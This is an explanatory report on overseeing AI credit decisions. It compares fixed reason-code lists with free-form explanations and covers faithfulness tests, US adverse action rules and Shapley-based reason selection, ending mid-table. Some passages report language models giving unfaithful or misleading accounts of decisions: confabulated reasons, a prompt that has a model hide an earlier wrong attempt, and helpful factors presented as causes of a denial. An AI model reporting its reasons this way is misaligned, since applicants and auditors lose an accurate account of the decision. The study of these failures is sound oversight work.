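# Fixed lists of reasons and free-form explanations in the oversight of AI decisions

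## What is a closed vocabulary of reasons, and what makes a reason faithful?

Banks, employers and schools use statistical models, and more recently language models, to help decide who gets a loan, a promotion or a place on a course. The people affected often have a right to reasons. US law requires creditors to state their principal reasons for turning someone down, and the EU's AI Act grants people a "clear and meaningful explanation" of decisions based on high-risk systems. Auditors and regulators use the same reasons to check the system. A system can pick its reasons from a fixed list, as US lenders have long done, or write them out in sentences, which language models have made easier. The two forms differ in what they let an overseer learn about a decision and in how easy they are to check.

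One applicant in the German Credit dataset, a collection of loan applications from 1970s Germany that researchers often use, wanted a loan over 48 months and had a checking account balance between 0 and 200 marks. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the data. The model estimated a 70% chance that this applicant was a bad credit risk, far above the 25% cut-off for denial. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote the applicant a letter explaining that the length of the loan had counted most, since approved applicants asked for around 18 months on average. The letter said that the low balance came second and that the applicant's credit history had "actually worked in your favor".

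A lender that uses a list might instead have sent two lines, "requested loan term too long" and "insufficient checking account balance". These lines come from a closed vocabulary, a fixed list from which every justification must come. Each entry is a reason code. The letter is a free-form explanation, written in natural language with no fixed set of permitted reasons. The list entries and the letter are both post-hoc explanations, because the forest produced its score before anyone looked for reasons. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, but that order doesn't prove that the text caused the answer.

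### Where the reasons come from

The letter and the two codes look very different but have the same origin. Van den Bulck and colleagues ran SHAP, a method that averages each feature's effect on the score over all combinations of the other features, and gave the three largest results to the language model. A lender could use the same numbers to select the codes. These are computed reasons, which means that a stated procedure derives them from the decision model, and anyone with the model and the data can repeat it.

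A self-reported reason is one that a model gives for its own decision. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt that has one language model both decide a loan application and write the message to the applicant. The prompt is for second attempts, after the model got the decision wrong, and it instructs the model to write the message as if this were the first evaluation. Nothing in the prompt requires the reasons in the message to match whatever produced the decision.

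Self-reports can be lists too. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, count a model's own selection of important input words as a self-explanation, alongside chains of thought and what-if statements. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, went further and gave models a vocabulary of just three strings. So form and source vary independently, and all four combinations exist:

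| | Computed from the decision model | Reported by the deciding model |
|---|---|---|
| **List** | The two codes above, read off the largest SHAP values | "Positive", "neutral" or "negative", chosen for each feature in the tests by AlMarri and colleagues |
| **Prose** | The denial letter from Van den Bulck and colleagues | The applicant's message in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* |

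The top right cell is the easiest to misread. When a language model picks a code such as "length of credit history" from a menu, it uses the same text prediction it would have used to write a sentence. The menu restricts the wording, but no step derives the reason from the computation behind the decision. Readers may assume otherwise because a code looks official and, in consumer credit, usually does come from a calculation.

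An experiment by AlMarri and colleagues shows how far such picks can differ from the computed effects of features on a model's predictions. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters estimated probabilities of bankruptcy, loan repayment and license expiration from tables of financial data. The researchers used SHAP values to determine whether each feature tended to push those estimates up, down or neither way. Separately, they gave each model a feature's name and asked it to describe the feature's impact using one of the three strings. Average agreement with the computed direction ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt also asked for a short explanation. Guessing would give 33%. The researchers suspect that the models relied more on the connotations of words like "cash" or "profit" in the feature names than on anything in their own predictions. The models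 were small and predicted poorly, and there were only 47 features, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier systems. The point about source still applies to a bigger model, because it would also be reporting on itself when it chose from the same three strings.

Neither source guarantees accuracy. Computed reasons can become inaccurate when a language model puts them into words, and Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often this happens across five models and four datasets. Between 93% and almost 100% of the applicant values the models stated were correct. The direction of a feature's influence was harder to get right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct 98.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. Most of these errors presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the denial. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favor, which is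 counterintuitive, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. The researchers call such an error a "plausible falsehood".

Self-reports can carry real information. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with random weights on five attributes of an option such as a condo. When asked in a new session how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights inferred from their choices. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. It was close to zero for the original models, which had never learned the weights, so common-sense guesses can't explain the result.

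The evidence on free-form explanations is more mixed. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models which option in a quiz question they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. With three open models, supplying the fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not significant with three other models, or with the first three when they had six options instead of four.

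### Faithful and plausible

A reason is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the decision. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for separating the two because researchers kept conflating them. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

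Asking people to rate explanations can't measure faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful if it helps users perform better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlights would still be a false account of how the system decided.

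Fluent prose makes the problem worse. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that an explanation of a credit decision with no basis in the model can be more persuasive than the correct one. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the way developers train language models favors plausible explanations over faithful ones.

Faithfulness also differs from being right about the world. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, quotes a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu that separates describing how a model decided from giving a correct argument for the answer. In Rastogi's data, about 32% of the specific complaints that a profile lacked some fact were wrong, because the fact was there. Such a complaint is false, but it could still be a faithful account of a model that overlooked the fact.

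Any explanation simpler than the model itself leaves something out, so it is unlikely to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use, which requires a way to measure faithfulness.

### Two tests that disagree

One common approach is to change the inputs that an explanation names and watch the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight the words supporting their answers, proposed two such tests. Write *s(x)* for the score the model gives its original decision on the full input *x*, and *R* for the set of inputs the explanation names. Then:

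comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

A higher comprehensiveness score is better because it means that removing the named inputs undermines the decision. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when the score is lower, which means the named inputs are enough to produce the decision on their own.

The two tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, though both seem like reasonable tests of the same thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a small example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*; their numbered features are replaced here with loan features. An application has four adverse features: a heavy debt burden, a long loan term, a low checking balance and many recent credit inquiries. The model's score for denial is 1.00. "Removing" a feature means setting it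 to a neutral value.

| Reasons named | Score with only these left | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan term, checking balance | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Checking balance, recent inquiries | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The first pair does better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. If the lender denies credit at scores above 0.5, the pairs tie when judged by the decision, because neither alone would have led to denial and removing either would have led to approval.

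The features in this example interact heavily. Removing the checking balance alone lowers the score by 0.10 and removing the inquiries alone lowers it by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.95. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that tests of this family tend to rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which is badly wrong here. A third measure, explanation infidelity, checks whether the numbers attached to the features predict the effect of changing each feature alone. The best explanation by that measure ranks debt burden and loan term highest, though this pair does worse than either of the other pairs on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

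Shanklin and colleagues draw a general lesson from such reversals: "faithful" is incompletely specified. Accuracy needs a definite claim to be accurate about, and a bare list of features doesn't supply one. "Loan term, checking balance" might mean that the application would have succeeded without these problems, or that these problems alone were enough to sink it. Before anyone can score the list, someone has to fix what the explanation claims, against which alternative inputs to test the claim, and how to combine the results of many comparisons into one number. In their notation the score is

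Faith(*e*) = *A*[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where *e* is the explanation, ν the distribution of comparisons, ℓ the rule that judges the model's response to each comparison and *A* the rule that combines the judgments, often a simple average. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, preserving how each one ranks explanations. From this they argue that the measures don't conflict the way two faulty thermometers do, since each computes its own quantity correctly. What the measures disagree about is the claim, and the use of the explanation has to settle that.

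This seems right for the measures they cover, but the framework admits only tests that compare a model's scores on different inputs. By design, it excludes the view that a faithful reason must match the model's internal computation. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this view and limit their conclusion to explanations that score or select input features. Written explanations need an extra step before the formulas apply, because a sentence doesn't specify which inputs to remove. Ambsdorf adapted both tests to written explanations of answers about images and found that the results need not correlate with a third measure proposed in the same thesis.

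An earlier paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), made a similar complaint. It called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and argued that explanations should be accurate in the sense that readers will take from them. One of its examples is directly relevant to reason codes. Some models consist of named building blocks, and a diagram of the blocks describes the computation exactly but misleads readers if a block doesn't do what its name suggests. A reason code also names part of a computation. "Length of credit history" can point to the right variable but give the applicant the wrong idea of what it measures.

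### Checking, gaps and inventions

An explanation can be faithful even if no outsider can verify that it is. A reason is auditable if someone other than the decider can check it with a known amount of effort and a known error rate. Other definitions stress preparation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires that the policy, scope, records and rule for deciding be fixed before the check begins, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) includes the time needed to verify a record among the things to measure. Prose can meet such standards. Van den Bulck and colleagues had a separate language model extract the claims from each letter and compared them with the SHAP results. When they checked 100 of these extractions by hand, 94 were entirely correct. But they had computed values to compare the claims against, and a self-reported explanation doesn't come with any.

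*Follow the Norm* (2026) takes a more relaxed view. It holds that accountability means judging the reasons an actor offers, so even a rationale given after the fact is useful evidence of a model's priorities. Such a rationale may help an auditor who wants to know whether a system cites acceptable grounds, but it is much less useful to an applicant who wants to know what caused their loan to be denied.

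A closed vocabulary has a coverage gap when the actual reason has no entry on the list. Free-form text is open to confabulation, a sincere-sounding reason that did not drive the decision. Both problems appear in one of the datasets used by Van den Bulck and colleagues. Their model flagged students for remedial classes whenever it put the risk of failing at 10% or more, and for a third of the flagged students the three most influential features all pointed toward passing. The strict cut-off is presumably why the model flagged these students, perhaps along with minor features. A list of student characteristics has no code for a strict cut-off. The language models writing the letters had both the predicted risk and the cut-off in their prompts and were free to mention them. Two of the models sometimes described strengths as weaknesses instead, writing to students who had never failed a class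 that they had "faced challenges in the past".

Free-form explanations let a system give its true reason, but they also let it invent one. A closed vocabulary limits what the system can invent, but it omits any reason its designers didn't foresee. If the rules require a code for every decision, a system whose true reason isn't on the list has to give a false one.

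## How do lenders turn a credit decision into a short list of reasons?

US law requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a credit decision, and they usually do so in a short list. They do not have to choose the reasons from a fixed list. How well the short list reflects the decision depends on what the law counts as a reason and how lenders calculate which reasons to include.

### Where the duty comes from

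Congress created the duty in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, which extended a 1974 ban on credit discrimination by sex and marital status to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. Since this part of the law took effect in March 1977, creditors have generally had 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. Anyone subject to "adverse action" has a right to a statement of reasons, which must give the specific reasons for the action. Adverse action includes rejecting an application, withdrawing credit already granted, changing the terms of an existing account, and refusing to lend roughly the amount, or on roughly the terms, the applicant requested. The letter reporting it is called an adverse action notice.

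*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, quotes the Senate report on the bill, which gave two purposes for the requirement. Lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. Applicants would also learn why their credit standing was weak, for example because they had moved to the area too recently, had just changed jobs or already owed too much.

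These purposes call for somewhat different notices. To deter discrimination, a notice has to name the factors the lender actually used, however strange they look. An applicant who wants to do better next time also needs to know which way each factor counted and how much it would have to change. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to disclose the actual factors but mostly does not require these further details.

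The 1976 amendments let an individual applicant recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages from a lender that breaks the rules. They also leave applicants free to seek the lender's credit standards through discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. A plaintiff could then compare those standards with the stated reasons. Lenders must keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant.

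Some applicants never see any reasons. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a section of Regulation B published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lets a lender give reasons only on request, provided it tells applicants that they have a right to a statement of reasons. They then have 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally, so an auditor may have no written reasons to review.

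### What counts as a reason

Under Regulation B, a lender can't just state that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. Either reason would fit almost any denial by a scoring system, so the applicant would learn very little from it.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the section, sets out more detailed requirements. Reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor considered or scored. If the decision came from a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors in that system, and the creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The interpretation doesn't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It also doesn't define "principal", so a lender whose model bases a denial on eight small factors has to decide for itself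 which of them are principal.

Under these requirements, a lender's stated reasons must be faithful to how it made the decision, whether or not they sound plausible. For example, a lender that scored the age of the applicant's car has to disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

However, the creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may read "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", even though the Senate report gave short residence as an example of what applicants would learn. Leaving out the direction does prevent a notice from giving the wrong one, as some of the letters tested by Van den Bulck and colleagues did.

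The same freedom makes it easier to issue notices about decisions made with machine-learning models. Consumer Compliance Outlook suggests that it may help lenders who know which variables drove a model's decision but can't clearly explain the connection to a consumer. Lenders still have to identify those variables.

Many credit decisions involve a person as well as a score. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to the factors the officer reviewed in the applicant's record. When a lender uses both a scorecard and an officer, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scorecard but fails the officer's review must get reasons from the review, even if the scorecard counted the same factors. If the score falls in a gray band where it doesn't decide the application, and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both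 stages. Some lenders also deny applications automatically because of certain facts, such as a bankruptcy, and they must disclose which fact led to the denial.

The same standard of accuracy applies to the officer's reasons and the scorecard's, but the scorecard's are easier to check because anyone with the scorecard and the application can recalculate the points. The officer's reasons are closer to a self-report, and the file may show only which documents were available.

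### A second list for the credit score

An adverse action notice often contains another list, of the key factors that hurt the consumer's credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a creditor that used the score in taking adverse action to disclose up to four of these factors, or five if one is the number of inquiries (requests to see the person's credit report). According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*, the creditor must also disclose the score itself and state that the agency that supplied the credit report didn't make the decision and can't explain it.

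The key factors explain only the credit score, so they can differ from the reasons for the lender's decision. Suppose an applicant has a mediocre score because of two late payments, but the lender refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low for the amount requested. The late payments belong in the list of key factors, and the low income in the list of reasons. The CFPB's interpretation states explicitly that disclosing the key factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons. An auditor who confused the two lists could wrongly conclude that a lender had hidden its real reason, even though the lender had disclosed it a few lines away.

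### The sample forms

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides ten sample forms for lenders to use or adapt. Form C-1 is a checklist of 23 reasons. Nine concern the applicant's credit record, from "No credit file" to "Bankruptcy". There are three each for credit references, employment, residence, and income and debts, and the last two are an incomplete application and inadequate collateral. In four of the 23, the reason is only that the lender could not verify something. Most of the reasons make the problem clear, but a few, such as "Length of employment", name a factor without specifying what was wrong with it.

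A line for "Other, specify" follows the listed reasons, so form C-1 is not strictly a closed vocabulary. A lender can write in any reason, and sometimes has to, because ticking the nearest listed reason doesn't satisfy the regulation if it isn't a factor the lender used. In the appendix's example, a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions should disclose "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Lenders can also add or replace entries or design their own forms. But proper use of the sample forms satisfies the regulation, which gives lenders some incentive to stay close to the printed wording. The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on applying these rules to complex algorithms and checklists.

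Form C-2 is a letter that offers ten listed reasons as sentence endings. For example, "Your Income" can be followed by "is below our minimum requirement" or "could not be verified". The letter reads like prose, but apart from a write-in line, its wording is as fixed as a checklist's.

Form C-3 is for lenders that use credit scoring. In its sample letter, the lender tells the applicant that they "did not score well compared with other applicants" and gives four reasons, including "Type of occupation" and "Insufficient bank references". The letter doesn't specify which other applicants, and using a different comparison group can change the reasons.

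### Choosing reasons on a points scorecard

A points scorecard awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. More points are always better, so a high number for delinquency means a good record of paying on time. To find the reasons for a denial, the lender needs a benchmark for each factor. If *s*ᵢ is the applicant's points on factor *i* and *m*ᵢ is the average for some comparison group, then

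shortfall on factor *i* = *m*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ

and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable comparison groups. One consists of applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other of all applicants.

An applicant might score 20 points for utilization (the share of available credit in use), 15 for length of credit history, 30 for recent inquiries and 40 for delinquency. The averages below are invented for illustration.

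| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 20 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 10 | 42 | 27 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 38 | 8 | 39 | 9 |
| Delinquency | 40 | 52 | 12 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 105 | 160 | 55 | 179 | 74 |

For the same scorecard, applicant and decision, utilization is the first reason under both methods. The second is delinquency if the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, and length of credit history if it compares the applicant with everyone.

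The difference arises because people who barely passed tend to have short credit histories too. They average 25 points on that factor, against 42 for all applicants, so a short history does little to explain why they got credit and this applicant didn't. Switching the benchmark from people who barely passed to all applicants adds 17 points to every applicant's history shortfall and takes 2 points off their delinquency shortfall. A lender that made this switch would cite short credit histories more often without changing any lending decisions.

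If the lender gave three reasons instead of two, both methods would list the same three in a different order. But on a scorecard with a dozen factors, the choice of benchmark can determine whether a factor appears in the notice at all.

Both lists consist of computed reasons, and each is faithful to the scorecard under its own comparison. This is the ambiguity that Shanklin and colleagues described. Regulation B lets the lender choose the comparison. Lenders may also use other methods if the results are "substantially similar" to those of either approach, but the interpretation doesn't specify how similar. They may calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. An auditor reproducing the reasons on a notice therefore needs the scorecard, the comparison group and the date of the averages, none of which the applicant receives.

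Given those, the check is subtraction. The points for one factor don't depend on the others, so the four shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's total and the benchmark total (55 points in the first comparison, 74 in the second). Complex models with interacting factors don't assign fixed points to each factor, so lenders that use them need other methods, such as those based on Shapley values.

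### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule, effective July 21, that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. In its summary on the page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau now states that there is no such liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

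The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) amendments to Regulation B left the duty to give reasons in place. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, lists adverse action notices among the parts left untouched. The statute itself also requires specific reasons (U.S. Code, 2011), so the bureau couldn't abolish that requirement just by amending the regulation.

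What applicants can do with a notice has changed more. Suppose a lender's notices often cite type of occupation, and denials on that ground fall mainly on one ethnic group. Before July, that pattern could have supported a claim under Regulation B without proof of intent. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that, under the new text, a neutral factor is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favor or disfavor a protected group. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on effects. Even so, notices are probably less effective at deterring discrimination, the first of the two purposes the Senate report gave for them.

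Overseers will also have less data. On May 1, 2026, the CFPB issued another rule that dropped denial reasons from the information lenders must report about small-business loans. Businesses can still obtain the reasons for their own denials, but the dropped data would have made it easier to compare reasons across lenders.

Two lawsuits challenge the April rule, but neither targets the notice duty. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The second suit began in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

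### The European approach

European law puts more weight on how the decision was made. Case C-203/22, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in February 2025, involved a person in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitled this person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how much different personal data would have changed the result might be. A notice that reads only "length of residence" can satisfy Regulation B, but it would be hard to defend as an explanation of the procedure. Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements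 of the decision. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal didn't name Article 86, but it did cover the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so it is less clear when applicants can rely on the right.

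## How accurate are reason codes when the credit model is complex?

A lender can calculate reasons from a points scorecard by subtraction, but a machine-learning model has no points to subtract. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of an applicant using 85% of their available credit. A scorecard treats that figure the same way in a fifteen-year credit file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments. Gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, can give it much more weight in one file than in the other. With such a model, how much the 85% figure hurt the applicant depends on what else is in the file and on which lower figure it is compared with.

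### Splitting a score difference into reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a procedure for choosing reasons from such models. Its six authors all worked at Wells Fargo, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank later filed a patent application for the method.

The procedure starts from a model that estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will default. The lender declines anyone whose *p* exceeds a cut-off. The calculation uses the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because developers usually fit credit models on that scale. It has four steps:

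1. Group features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments, into one factor.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Subtract the reference's log-odds from the declined applicant's, and divide the difference among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

If the factors don't interact, the third step is the same subtraction as on a scorecard. If they do, the lender starts with the reference and switches its factors to the declined applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the log-odds change at each switch. The changes depend on the order, so the method averages them over every possible order. The result is called a baseline Shapley value. For two factors, with *f* for the log-odds, *D* for the declined applicant's values and *A* for the approved reference's:

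share of factor 1 = ½[*f*(*D*₁, *D*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *D*₂)] + ½[*f*(*D*₁, *A*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *A*₂)]

The shares always add up to the full difference. With *K* factors, the lender must run the model on 2^*K* combinations, or 32 for five factors and about a million for twenty.

Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. They trained a neural network on ten features, grouped the features into five factors and set the cut-off for denial at a 25% risk of default. Two declined applicants received these shares:

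| Factor | Applicant with 29% default risk | Applicant with 86% default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit file | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilization | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Late payments | 0.00 | 4.48 |
| Difference from reference | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Grouping matters for the second applicant. When the researchers treated all ten features separately, three measures of late payment ranked first, second and fourth, so three of the reasons on a four-reason notice would have been about the same problem. Grouping also avoids running the model on impossible records. Switching features one by one can produce a record with two late accounts in the past six months and none in the past twelve, and the model's output for such a record means very little.

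This example shows how the arithmetic works, but it doesn't test whether the resulting reasons are accurate.

### Which approved applicant?

The reference in this example was strong, at the 75th percentile of every feature and with a default risk of 1.6%. The first applicant missed the 25% cut-off by only 0.22 on the log-odds scale, but the shares divide up the full difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. About 93% of the difference the reasons account for is therefore the gap between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

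The procedure works with any approved reference. Nair and colleagues say it is common to use values at or near the best possible, and suggest that something like the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point on the approval line, which would show the applicant the smallest changes needed, and the nearest point the applicant could reach by changing only some features. But they note that the nearest point depends on a line that is itself an estimate, and that a lender may struggle to explain to customers why each of them had a different reference.

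Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who just qualified. Such people are one of the two comparison groups that Regulation B permits. Applicants also learn more from a nearby reference, since comparison with a near-perfect record is of little help to someone who missed by 0.22. The argument is convincing as a guide to good practice but weaker as a reading of the law, because the other permitted group is all applicants.

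Even a reference near the line leaves a lot open. Sudjianto and Burakov, the first of whom also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, simulated credit bureau records and trained boosted trees to decline the riskiest 20%. They compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen in two ways. One set was a random sample of narrow passes. The other consisted of the narrow passes whom the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant. One applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit:

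| | Random narrow passes | Most similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| References with a late payment | 54% | 100% |
| References' average utilization | 53% | 27% |
| Share for late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share for revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share for age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| All other shares | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant is compared with the random sample, late payments are the main reason and credit card use isn't a reason. The similar applicants all had late payments too, so this applicant differs from them mostly in credit card use. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large, but the leading reason changed for 32% of declined applicants.

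Errors in the model mattered much less. The data were simulated, so the researchers knew each applicant's true risk. Replacing the model's estimates with the true risks, while keeping the same references, changed the leading reason for about 7% of applicants. Training the model with either of two other software libraries changed the leading reason for 3% to 6%. A lender that validates its model but puts no effort into choosing the references may be neglecting the larger source of variation.

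The third share in the table is odd because the age of the file counted against this applicant even though their oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov designed the simulation so that a young file lowers risk when utilization is high, and they don't suggest that real lending works this way. But a model that learned such a pattern would produce the reason "length of credit history", and the applicant would take it to mean that their history was too short. Nair and colleagues want lenders to prevent this by constraining the model so that an older file can never raise the predicted risk.

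### When two problems count only together

Choosing a suitable reference doesn't determine how to divide the effect of factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Reduction if only this factor is corrected |
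|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

History and utilization get 2 each because whichever switches second adds all 4, and each comes second in half of the orders. A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting both would lower the log-odds by 5.5, but correcting utilization and delinquency would lower them by 7. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilization wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here, but a model with a dozen factors could have the same problem further down the ranking.

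Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the last column, an obvious remedy, fails for either-or penalties. Suppose the model adds a single penalty of 4 if an applicant has a short history or high utilization, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the last column would show zero for each, and the notice could omit the largest penalty on the application.

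The Shapley shares are 2 and 2 in this case as well, so nobody could tell from them whether the applicant needs to fix one problem or both. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule, but they conclude that a lender using Shapley shares has to justify letting the division of joint effects decide what an applicant is told. A lender could at least look for such cases with little extra computation, since the procedure already calculates every score needed for the last column.

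### Tests on real credit records

The most detailed evidence on how explanation tools perform comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, conducted the study with Stanford's business school, using records from a national credit bureau on people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the work. The companies that supplied the tools had an interest in the results, but the researchers designed and ran the tests.

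The researchers built four models to predict default. The two simple ones, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each used 44 features. The two complex ones, a set of boosted trees (XGBoost) and a larger neural network, each used all 652. The complex models predicted better. On a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.87 and 0.86, against 0.82 and 0.80 for the simple ones. Four companies also supplied models of their own.

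Seven companies took part in the wider project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them submitted reasons for denials, and the researchers added four versions of open-source tools. The published results don't identify the companies, so readers can't use them to confirm or refute a particular vendor's claims about its product.

The nine tools fell into three groups:

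- Four used SHAP and picked the features that pushed the predicted risk up most. Unlike the Wells Fargo procedure, SHAP compares the applicant with a whole dataset instead of one reference.
- Two used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant.
- Three used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs around one applicant and reads the reasons from that.

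The researchers had each tool name four features for each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk was above a 10% cut-off. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests of what they call fidelity. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named features. If those features explain the denial, the model should reject the match too. In the second, they changed the four features in the applicant's favor and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. As a benchmark, they repeated both tests with four random features.

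| Test | SHAP, upward effects only | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| Matched applicants approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted default risk | −4 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Rejected applicants who would now pass | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
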